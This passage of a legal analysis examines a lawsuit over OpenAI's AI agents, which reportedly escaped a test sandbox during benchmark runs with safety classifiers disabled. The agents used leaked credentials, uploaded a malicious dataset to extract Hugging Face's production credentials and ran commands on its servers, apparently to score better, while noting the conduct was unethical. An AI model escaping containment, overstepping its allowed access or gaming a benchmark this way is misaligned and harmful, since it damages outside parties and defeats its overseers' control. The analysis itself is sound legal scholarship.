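Still, LASST doesn't have to show that every hour was separate from the lawsuit. The Supreme Court was satisfied with evidence that "some or all" of the medical association's effort was independent of its case. If LASST spent only 24 hours and the judge threw out two-thirds of them as preparation for the lawsuit, the remaining eight would be worth $640 at the rate above, which is more than a trifle. A briefing given to regulators is also better evidence than an internal investigation, because it had an audience and a purpose apart from the lawsuit. The dates will matter a good deal, because briefings from early August would look like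 public education, while briefings from the week before the filing would look more like publicity for the lawsuit. OpenAI could ask for LASST's calendars, drafts and emails in discovery, and LASST would have to decide how much of its lawyers' confidential work to reveal to prove what the hours were for.

### What would change in federal court

LASST's position would be much weaker under federal law. The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. For about 40 years, advocacy groups met this test by citing *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which the California Supreme Court found persuasive in its Aetna ruling. In that case, a landlord had falsely told Black apartment-seekers that nothing was available. The US Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue because the landlord's conduct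 had impaired the group's counselling service for home-seekers and drained its resources.

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court read *Havens* much more narrowly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Doctors and medical groups that opposed abortion had sued over looser federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The groups said they had been forced to pay for studies, petition the government and educate the public, at the expense of their other work. The court unanimously ruled against them. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. He called *Havens* an unusual case in which the landlord's lies had directly interfered with a service the group already provided.

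LASST's briefings look a lot like the work that the medical groups described. To satisfy a federal judge, LASST would have to show that the breach disrupted a service it was already running. The reported allegations include no such disruption.

That probably isn't a good reason for OpenAI to move the case to federal court, and the move might not be possible. The two sides would have to come from different states, and a corporation counts as coming from both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it is headquartered. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, as the Florida Attorney General notes in a separate suit. If LASST is also incorporated in Delaware, as many American nonprofits are, both sides come from Delaware and the case has to stay in the San Francisco court.

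Even if OpenAI could move the case to federal court, it would then have to show that the case belonged there, which means arguing that LASST has a real injury. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a parking company moved a case to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it because the plaintiffs had no injury. The appeals court ordered the case back to state court and criticised the company for wasting the federal courts' time.

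The federal ruling could be more useful to OpenAI inside the state case. Proposition 64 declared that private plaintiffs must be injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution", and the California Supreme Court relied on *Havens* when it interpreted that requirement. OpenAI could argue that California's test should become stricter now that the federal one has. That argument has some support in an old rule of interpretation, under which a statute that refers to a general body of law usually follows that law as it changes.

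The Aetna court, however, relied on *Kwikset* and the fact that staff time costs money as well as on *Havens*. It also noted that Proposition 64 had replaced the federal rule on causation with its own. A San Francisco trial judge and the Court of Appeal both have to follow the Aetna ruling. Only the California Supreme Court could narrow it, so OpenAI would most likely make this argument early to preserve it for an appeal.

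## Whether the breach fits California's anti-hacking law

The complaint's wording, as Bot Mutiny quotes and describes it, matches three of the 14 offences in subdivision (c) of the CDAFA. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused the access, that it took or used data from them, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant". Any one of these would be enough for the unlawful-prong claim. The offences are crimes, but this is a civil case, so LASST only has to show that a violation more likely than not took place. Each offence also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and what OpenAI's staff knew is a separate dispute.

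| Offence | Elements apart from knowledge | Alleged act that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, paragraph (7) | Accessing a computer system, or causing access to it, without permission | Agents used leaked credentials and entered Hugging Face's internal systems |
| Taking data, paragraph (2) | Accessing a system, then taking, copying or using data from it without permission | Agents obtained production credentials and other confidential information |
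| Introducing a contaminant, paragraph (8) | Putting harmful computer instructions, as the statute defines them, into someone's system | An agent uploaded a malicious dataset |

The legislature last amended the law in 2019, before anyone was running AI agents like these. Its definitions are still broad enough to cover most of what the agents did, but it is much less clear that they cover what OpenAI did.

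### Access

California's anti-hacking law defines accessing a computer as gaining entry to it, instructing it, communicating with it, or causing it to receive, process or output data. Logging in with a password counts, and so does sending a file that a server will process. Ordinary web browsing probably counts too, so the law depends heavily on the words "without permission" to separate hacking from normal internet use.

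The agents' alleged conduct meets this definition in several ways. They communicated with Hugging Face's systems by trying the leaked credentials, made its servers process a dataset and return secrets, and instructed the servers by running their own commands. OpenAI has reported that agents ran code there, so it would struggle to deny that access took place.

OpenAI could argue that its own computers did not contact Hugging Face for some of the steps, because the agents carried them out from an application they had taken over at Modal. But the law's definition doesn't require a direct connection, and human hackers routinely work through other people's machines, so accepting this defence would let many of them escape the law.

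### Whether anyone gave the agents permission

The statute does not define "without permission". The best-known case on the subject is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought together people's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it offered a prize to users who recruited their friends, and with the users' agreement it caused Facebook to send invitations. Facebook ordered Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

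The Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken both the CDAFA and the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its letter. Power's users had let it into their accounts, but they could not overrule Facebook. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box. He needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building, and he loses the bank's permission if it throws him out.

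#### Leaked credentials

The agents had a weaker claim to permission than Power did, because nothing suggests that the owners of the leaked credentials meant to let anyone use them.

Reading the public dataset that contained the credentials was probably lawful. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. Using the credentials is different because the area behind a login is closed to the public.

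OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face never told the agents to stay out, whereas Facebook told Power to in a letter. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Power arguably had permission until the letter arrived. But that permission came from users who had agreed to give Power access, and the agents had no such agreement.

Using a working password does not by itself avoid liability under section 502. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a private detective paid a police officer and a telephone company employee to look up confidential records in databases to which they had valid access. The Ninth Circuit said that a person who logs in with a valid password can still violate section 502 by then taking or using the information improperly. An outsider who uses someone else's password would have a weaker defense than those insiders.

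#### The uploaded dataset

OpenAI has a better argument about the malicious dataset. Hugging Face lets the public upload datasets and processes them automatically, so in a sense it invited the upload. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a software support company was allowed to download Oracle's files for its customers, but used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit found no violation of the CDAFA, because using a prohibited method to take files is not a crime under that law if one is generally allowed to take them.

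The comparison fails once the agents took production credentials, however, because Hugging Face did not generally allow outsiders to have them. An older case is closer to what the agents did. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, on the early internet. It spread partly by exploiting flaws in two programs that any user could contact, one for sending mail and one for looking up other users. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court found that this was unauthorised access because Morris had not used either program for anything like its intended function. Uploading a dataset to extract credentials is not the intended use of a dataset service either.

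The CDAFA also exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, meaning acts reasonably necessary to the person's work assignment. OpenAI's staff were doing their jobs when they ran the tests, but the exemption would cover the breach only if it also covered entering another company's servers, which no one's assignment at OpenAI required.

### Data

The statute defines data as information, software or instructions in any form, including information only passing through a computer. Production credentials, private source code and benchmark answers qualify. LASST does not have to show that the data was valuable or that Hugging Face lost the use of it, since copying is enough.

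Paragraph (2) doesn't require LASST to prove why the agents wanted the data either. According to Constantin, LASST alleges that they wanted information that would help them score better. Motive would matter under paragraph (1), a separate offence for using data to carry out a fraud or to wrongfully obtain money, property or data.

Paragraph (2) is difficult for LASST because it applies to a person who "knowingly accesses" a system and, unlike paragraph (7), does not mention causing access. If the judge decides that OpenAI caused the access but did not carry it out, OpenAI could be liable for the access under paragraph (7) but not for the data under paragraph (2).

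Subdivision (j) may solve this problem for LASST. It treats a person in one jurisdiction who causes access "by any means" to a computer in another as having personally accessed the computer in both. LASST would have to show where OpenAI's machines and Hugging Face's servers were. OpenAI could object that subdivision (j) applies to actions "under this section", while LASST is suing under the UCL. That objection seems weak, because a claim under the UCL's unlawful prong depends on whether OpenAI violated section 502, and subdivision (j) is one of the rules for deciding that.

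### Whether the dataset was a "computer contaminant"

The contaminant allegation is probably the weakest of the three. The statute defines a contaminant as a set of computer instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" within a computer or network without the permission of the information's owner. Its main examples are viruses and worms, but the definition is not limited to them.

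The malicious dataset caused Hugging Face's servers to transmit information without permission. It is less obviously a set of instructions, since most datasets are collections of text, images or numbers. The statute's definition of a computer program covers instructions "and related data", but its definition of a contaminant mentions only instructions. OpenAI could argue that the legislature deliberately left plain data out.

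The answer depends on what was in the file. If it contained a script or template that the servers executed, it contained instructions. If it only gave the location of a confidential file, and the servers fetched that file because nobody had programmed them to refuse, OpenAI could more plausibly call it ordinary input that exploited a flaw.

A federal judge read this offence fairly narrowly in 2011, in a case brought by iPhone users who said apps were sending their personal information to advertisers. She took it to be aimed at viruses, worms and other malware that takes over a computer's normal operation. Even that reading might cover the dataset, because disclosing passwords to outsiders is not part of the normal operation of Hugging Face's servers.

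LASST could avoid much of this argument by relying instead on the commands that the agents later ran on Hugging Face's servers, which are plainly computer instructions. LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI knowingly introduced them. That may be harder than proving that OpenAI knowingly caused access, because nobody at OpenAI wrote the commands or chose where to run them.

### What it means to cause access

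Paragraph (7) gives LASST its best chance because it covers anyone who causes a computer system "to be accessed." Lotz reports that LASST attributes the violation to OpenAI's own decisions, including disabling the safeguards against hacking and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. On this theory, LASST doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI typed a command or picked Hugging Face as a target.

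The statute does not specify how closely a decision must be connected to the access. OpenAI could argue that "causes" requires more than supplying the means, because paragraph (6) creates a separate offence for a person who "provides or assists in providing a means of accessing" a system illegally. If a company caused access whenever it built something that later broke into a computer, paragraph (6) would add little.

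OpenAI did more than that, however. It chose the benchmark, started the agents, supplied their computing power and kept the tests running. LASST could also ask to add a claim under paragraph (6), which is not among the reported allegations. But it would then have to identify the means of access that OpenAI knowingly provided and show that OpenAI provided it without permission.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) considered whether the CFAA, a federal law, could cover incidents like this one. At the time, no court had applied it to a frontier AI model. The firm pointed to *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) as guides. In *Bowen*, Porsche sent a remote software update to customers' cars that caused unintended damage. The judge held that a car owner had adequately alleged an intentional violation of the CFAA. Both cases suggest that a person can access a computer through software that runs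 without supervision. *Morris* also suggests that the person need not select each machine the software enters.

Schneier, a security expert, has asked how the July breach differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One large difference is that OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them out of other people's computers, while Morris built his worm to enter them and Porsche meant its update to reach its customers' cars.

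### Amazon's case against an AI shopping agent

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first federal appeals ruling on whether the maker of an AI agent accesses the systems that the agent uses. OpenAI would probably cite it first, because Amazon based its state claim on paragraph (7), the offence LASST also relies on, and has lost so far.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, tried to block them, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She relied on *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized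 by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges looked at which computers were communicating. The user's browser exchanged data with Amazon, but Perplexity's servers never did. The judges also held that the Assistant could not be what accessed Amazon, because the CFAA applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced". They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

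The panel quickly rejected Amazon's California claim along with the federal one. It accepted that access is a broader concept under the CDAFA, but said that the law still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access", who in this case was the user.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* on the ground that the earlier court had focused mainly on authorisation and had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook. It found *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) more similar. In that case, the trial court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers.

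Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision therefore stands, but it is not a final judgment. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to Chesney. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation.

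### An agent that nobody sent

The facts of the July breach differ from those in the Perplexity case in ways that mostly help LASST. Comet's users asked the Assistant to shop on Amazon, used their own accounts, and communicated with Amazon from their own computers. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, summed up the ruling by saying that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. No outside user operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them their tasks, and they entered systems by using other people's credentials and exploiting software flaws.

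The panel also left room for cases like this one by declining to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a website. HaystackID notes that the panel recognised that more autonomous systems could present different facts. Ropes & Gray warned developers that an agent that contacts another company's servers without going through a user's device may be treated differently. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the outcome as a better precedent than Chesney's ruling, but noted that the panel had kept its opinion narrow. In a comment on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman complained that a software provider can now become the responsible party by crossing a line that the court has not defined. A company that launches its own agents on its own tests is a good deal closer to that line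 than Perplexity was.

However, OpenAI could argue that because there was no user, nobody accessed Hugging Face. Perplexity's users wanted the Assistant to go to Amazon, but no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to go to Hugging Face. If the agents are tools and no person directed them there, the breach looks more like an accident involving a tool than a person's use of one.

The panel had no reason to consider that possibility because it had already found a person who accessed Amazon. But its reasoning weakens one of LASST's two theories. Lotz reports that LASST alleges both that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that the company's employees or officers caused the access. An agent that is not a person cannot commit the offence, so the first theory works only if the judge treats the agents' acts as OpenAI's own. The second theory fits the panel's phrase about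 the person "causing the access", and OpenAI is the only candidate. AB 316, the state law that bars a defendant from blaming an autonomous AI, also makes it harder to argue that the breach was an accident.

The San Francisco judge may find the Ninth Circuit's reading of the California statute persuasive but does not have to follow it, because only California's appellate courts can bind a state trial judge on what the state's statutes mean. LASST can argue that the panel gave too little weight to the words "causes to be accessed", which have no counterpart in the CFAA provision Amazon relied on.

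### Reading a criminal law in a civil case

When the meaning of a criminal statute is in real doubt, courts usually choose the reading that favours the defendant. This principle, the rule of lenity, also applies in civil cases, because a statute should mean the same thing whether a prosecutor or a private plaintiff invokes it. The *Amazon* panel relied on it partly because a ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

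California's rule of lenity is weaker than the federal one. Under section 4 of the state's Penal Code, courts must read criminal laws according to "the fair import of their terms", not strictly as the old rule required. California judges still use lenity, but generally only to choose between two readings that are about equally convincing. The legislature also declared at the start of section 502 that it wanted to "expand the degree of protection" against unauthorised access, which favours a broad reading.

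Lenity would do little to help OpenAI on the meaning of "without permission". In a 2010 ruling in *Power Ventures*, the trial judge worried that people might commit a crime under section 502 just by breaking a website's terms of use, which few people read. He therefore held that a user acts without permission only by getting around a technical barrier. The agents got around several at Hugging Face, so they would have acted without permission even under this narrow reading. The *Amazon* panel also described the CFAA's purpose as preventing intentional intrusion into other people's computers, and the agents' conduct is a much clearer example of intrusion than the shopping in that case.

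The principle has more force when applied to "causes". Taking data can carry up to three years in prison, and so can unauthorised access if the victim reasonably spends more than $5,000 checking its systems for damage. A judge might hesitate to read "causes" in a way that could make a programmer a criminal because their faulty software connects to the wrong server. LASST's best answer is that the word "knowingly" already protects that programmer, so the judge need not narrow "causes" as well.

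## Whether OpenAI can be liable for what its agents did

All three hacking offences that LASST relies on require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The reported allegations do not include anyone at OpenAI telling its agents to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its staff learned of the breach about a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

Lotz reports that LASST has two theories of how OpenAI nevertheless acted knowingly. Under one, the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and LASST treats their knowledge as OpenAI's. Under the other, employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true. The theory about employees has the sounder legal basis, but LASST will need a lot of evidence to prove it. The theory about the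 agents needs less evidence because OpenAI has published some of the agents' reasoning, but a judge would have to go well beyond existing law to accept it.

LASST also cites AB 316, a state law that took effect in January 2026 and bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI for harm. The law should help LASST link OpenAI's decisions to the breach, but it probably does not help prove what anyone knew.

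### What OpenAI's staff had to know

Under section 7 of California's Penal Code, to act "knowingly" a person must know the facts that bring the act within the law, but need not know that the act is illegal. An engineer who had never heard of the CDAFA could therefore still violate it. However, the engineer would probably have to know that OpenAI's agents were entering, or would enter, other people's computers without the owners' permission.

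LASST can argue that OpenAI's staff did not need to know which computers the agents would enter. Paragraph (7), the offence that gives LASST its best case, covers access to "any computer", so it may be enough that staff knew the agents would enter someone else's. Law360 summarizes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok". That allegation is too broad, because agents can run amok inside OpenAI's own network, for example by overloading a server, without affecting anyone else's. LASST needs evidence that staff knew about the danger to outsiders.

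Timing is a bigger problem. Knowledge usually concerns something that already exists, such as a car being stolen, but the agents entered Hugging Face four days after OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. People can also know that their actions will have a certain result, but the Model Penal Code, an influential draft that California has not adopted, requires them to be aware that the result is practically certain. If OpenAI's managers thought there was a 20 per cent chance that agents would escape and attack another company, they knew only of a risk. Evidence that they learned of earlier intrusions and kept the tests running would help LASST more than evidence of weak security.

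LASST does not have to show that OpenAI's leaders knew, because under section 2332 of the Civil Code a company generally has notice of whatever its employees know and ought to report. One engineer's knowledge might be enough. LASST might also try to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together different employees' knowledge of large cash withdrawals that the bank had failed to report. If one OpenAI team knew that agents had reached the internet and another knew that the next tests would run without classifiers, together they would have known that the tests were dangerous, but not that the agents would break into another company.

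### Willful blindness

The leading modern case on willful blindness concerns an American patent on a deep fryer, held by the French appliance maker SEB. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied almost everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. It sold its fryers to American companies and later said it had not known about SEB's patent.

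Justice Alito wrote for the US Supreme Court in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. He distinguished this from recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is not knowing of a risk one should have known about.

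Under this standard, a manager who restarts a test after agents have escaped once, hoping the rebuilt server will contain them, is at worst reckless. The manager would be willfully blind if they thought agents were very probably attacking outside systems and told staff not to look at the network logs. Poor monitoring would not be enough, because companies fail to look for many reasons, including cost and overconfidence. LASST would need evidence of a deliberate effort to avoid knowing, similar to Pentalpha's decision to withhold information from its lawyer.

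*Global-Tech* interpreted a federal patent law, so the San Francisco judge does not have to follow it when interpreting California's anti-hacking law. But the Supreme Court took the idea of willful blindness from criminal cases, so the ruling is a more natural guide to a criminal law than most patent rulings would be. The judge could also adopt a looser version of the test, and LASST would benefit most from one that treated ignoring repeated warnings as deliberately avoiding knowledge.

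The theory about employees has a good chance of surviving a demurrer, because LASST does not need evidence at that stage. A demurrer must also defeat a whole claim, not just one theory behind it. If LASST has alleged enough about OpenAI's staff, the judge can let the hacking claim proceed without deciding whether an AI agent can know anything.

### Whether an agent's knowledge counts as OpenAI's

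The complaint treats the agents' written reasoning as evidence of knowledge. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and an OpenAI blog post in which another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

If human employees had written those notes while breaking into Hugging Face to finish a work assignment, OpenAI would face a serious risk of liability. California employers are generally liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employees break company rules. In *Perez v. Van Groningen & Sons* (1986), a farm worker gave his nephew a ride on a tractor although the company had banned passengers. The nephew fell off and was injured, and the California Supreme Court held the company liable.

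Unlike employees, AI agents are not people, so they may not qualify as legal agents, meaning those who act on another's behalf. Section 2296 of the Civil Code allows "any person" to be a legal agent. Section 7 of the Penal Code counts corporations as persons, which is why OpenAI can violate the anti-hacking law, but it does not mention software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that many judges follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit took the same view of Perplexity's shopping assistant. If an AI agent is only a tool, OpenAI may still be responsible for damage it does, but the tool has no knowledge that could be attributed to OpenAI.

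California law sometimes attributes a program's acts to the person using it. Under the state's electronic-transactions law, two programs can make a binding contract even if no human was aware of what they were doing. This helps LASST argue that OpenAI was the one who accessed Hugging Face. It helps much less in proving OpenAI's knowledge, because forming a contract does not depend on either side knowing a particular fact.

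#### A crypto trade in Singapore

Courts in Singapore have had to decide whose knowledge matters when a program acts. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused the trading firm B2C2's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences depended on whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered what B2C2's programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until it made the trades, and ruled for B2C2.

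An American judge who took the same approach would look to OpenAI's staff. But B2C2's programmer had decided in advance what the program would do in each situation, whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own targets and methods. The trial judge in Singapore said the law might have to develop for an AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. LASST could cite that remark, though it was not part of the ruling and no American court has to follow it.

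#### The argument for counting it

Criminal law assumes that a human is responsible for wrongdoing, but Just Security notes that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that when companies hand decisions to algorithms, courts should be able to treat those algorithms as part of the company's mind. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by using software where an employee would have had guilty knowledge.

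In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue instead that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. On that view, a court would not need to decide what an agent knew. The difficulty for LASST is that the legislature chose the word "knowingly", and a trial judge cannot replace it with a standard of reasonable care.

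Counting agents' reasoning as company knowledge could also encourage developers to hide or destroy evidence that researchers rely on to notice when a model is doing something dangerous. If a sentence such as "this is hacking" could make the developer liable, the developer would have a reason to train models not to write such things, or to delete the records. Developers also need an incentive to read the reasoning, but the doctrine of willful blindness may already provide one if staff deliberately avoid reading it.

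#### Two statutory obstacles

OpenAI could point to subdivision (e) of section 502, which attributes a minor's conduct to the parent or guardian who has custody when a computer owner sues. It could argue that the legislature wrote an explicit rule when it wanted to make one party liable for another's hacking, and wrote none for software. LASST's best reply is that parents needed a special rule because children are separate people, which a company's own programs are not.

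Another obstacle under the UCL is the rule in *Emery v. Visa* that a defendant must have taken part in and controlled the practice. The rule does not protect OpenAI from responsibility for its employees, because companies can act only through people. It could matter if LASST's theory treats the agents as separate actors, but OpenAI would then have to argue that it did not control its own agents, which is close to the argument AB 316 forbids.

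### The law against blaming the AI

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. The section covers defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). OpenAI both developed and used the agents, and the complaint calls it their "developer and deployer".

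Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the State Assembly, wrote the bill, which the Assembly passed by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its members, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the banned defence had worked. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

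TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They worried that judges would read it as banning any evidence about how an AI had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's share of the blame. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators added a subdivision in September 2025 to address this. The final text preserves any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of others. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that October.

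#### What it does for LASST

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and it closely fits one argument OpenAI might make. LASST relies on decisions such as running the tests without classifiers to show that OpenAI "caused" the access. OpenAI might reply that the agents' own choice to attack Hugging Face broke the link between those decisions and the breach. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, another bill analysis, notes that defendants can normally argue that an independent force broke the causal chain. AB 316 should stop OpenAI from arguing that its own agents were such a force.

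OpenAI could still use the clause about causation to argue that something else caused the breach, such as the flaw in Artifactory or the credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. The line between permitted evidence of causation and a forbidden claim that the AI acted autonomously is far from clear. Evidence about other people's fault will probably matter less here than in a damages case, because courts mainly use comparative fault to divide damages, and LASST is not asking for any.

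The ban has much less effect on the question of knowledge. A defence normally lets a defendant avoid liability after the plaintiff has proved the claim, but knowledge is part of the claim LASST has to prove. OpenAI does not have to argue that the AI acted autonomously to say that no employee knew the agents would enter another company's computers. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still "establish all the elements", and defendants can present evidence to rebut them. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told senators that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to "prove their case".

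A letter to Newsom published by the University of San Diego (2025), home of one of the bill's sponsors, compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot blame the dog for a bite. The comparison also shows the limit of the law, since the owner's liability comes from other rules and not from the rule against blaming the dog.

AB 316 may even weaken LASST's theory about the agents' knowledge. The Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the bill as preserving human responsibility "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". If AI agents are tools, they don't know things in the sense the Penal Code requires.

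#### Whether it covers this case

The banned defence concerns "the harm to the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST, the plaintiff. The statute covers AI that a plaintiff *alleges* caused harm, so LASST's claim of lost staff time may be enough for it to apply. It would be odd if that loss could support a lawsuit under the Aetna ruling but not count as harm under the statute.

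OpenAI could make a more technical argument, that AB 316 only bars it from saying its agents autonomously harmed the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST can reply that the two harms cannot be separated, since its own loss came from the attack. Under section 4 of the Civil Code, judges are also to read the code liberally to achieve its purposes, and letting OpenAI blame its agents just because someone other than the victim sued would undercut the purpose of AB 316. LASST probably has the stronger argument, but the issue would be simpler if Hugging Face had sued.

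LASST's request for an injunction under the UCL is less of a problem. The AI law applies to "an action" against a defendant, with no exception for cases that do not seek damages. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes it as covering "civil defendants" generally. But the legislature placed it next to the state's basic negligence law, and the Senate analyses discuss personal injuries and careless companies, not unfair competition. A judge would need a strong reason to let that background override the words "an action".

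AB 316 has been in force for less than a year, so the San Francisco judge may have to interpret it without guidance from an appellate court.

### Negligence and strict liability

Many lawyers who wrote about the July breach thought negligence was a better fit than hacking laws. Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) points to OpenAI's deliberate choice to disable its classifiers and run models capable of hacking in an environment that did not contain them. A plaintiff claiming negligence would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm, but would not have to prove that anyone knew what the agents were going to do. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that foreseeability will become easier to prove if more agents break into other companies' systems.

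A negligence claim would be promising for Hugging Face, which had to repair its systems, but LASST could not easily use one. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas storage site sued over customers they lost when thousands of residents moved out. The California Supreme Court held that they could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. LASST's lost staff time is also a purely financial loss, and LASST is further removed from the accident than those businesses were. The UCL lets LASST avoid that rule, but LASST then has to prove knowledge for its hacking claim.

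In a November suit, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing its models without adequate safeguards. Proof of that would show that OpenAI knew it was taking a risk, but not necessarily that it knowingly caused access to anyone's computer, which LASST needs to show under the unlawful prong.

A stricter rule would remove questions of knowledge and care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, by Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School, puts AI in a legal category that has traditionally included blasting with explosives. Companies that carry out such activities are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Such a rule would make Hugging Face's case much easier, but LASST would still have lost only staff time.

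In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) also wants new liability rules, but objects to describing AI as an almost uncontrollable force. She thinks OpenAI's talk of relentless models made an ordinary failure of control sound like proof of their power. In her view, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and exposed an outsider to harm, with "no clear liability" for doing so. Her account supports LASST's decision to focus on employees' choices. But if she is right that liability is unclear, LASST may be trying to use an old anti-hacking law to cover conduct that legislators have not addressed.

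### How federal and British law compare

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be harder for LASST to use, even if the law let it sue. Its main ban on obtaining information requires "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation, a stricter standard than "knowingly". Foley Hoag doubts that the federal law applies, because no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about another part of the federal law, which covers recklessly causing damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that a prosecutor or victim could call it reckless to disable safeguards on a model built to exploit software while leaving it some connection to the internet. But the provision they cite still requires intentional access, even though the resulting damage need only be reckless. *United States v. Morris*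 does not remove that requirement. Morris said he had not meant his worm to do any harm, and the court held that he only had to intend the unauthorised access, not the damage. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff intended any access.

The same lawyers advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, who approved it and what was supposed to contain the model, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a claim of recklessness. In a case that depends on what the company knew, those records could just as easily hurt it. A memo explaining why managers believed the rebuilt server was secure would help OpenAI, but a memo warning that agents would very probably escape and attack outsiders would help LASST.

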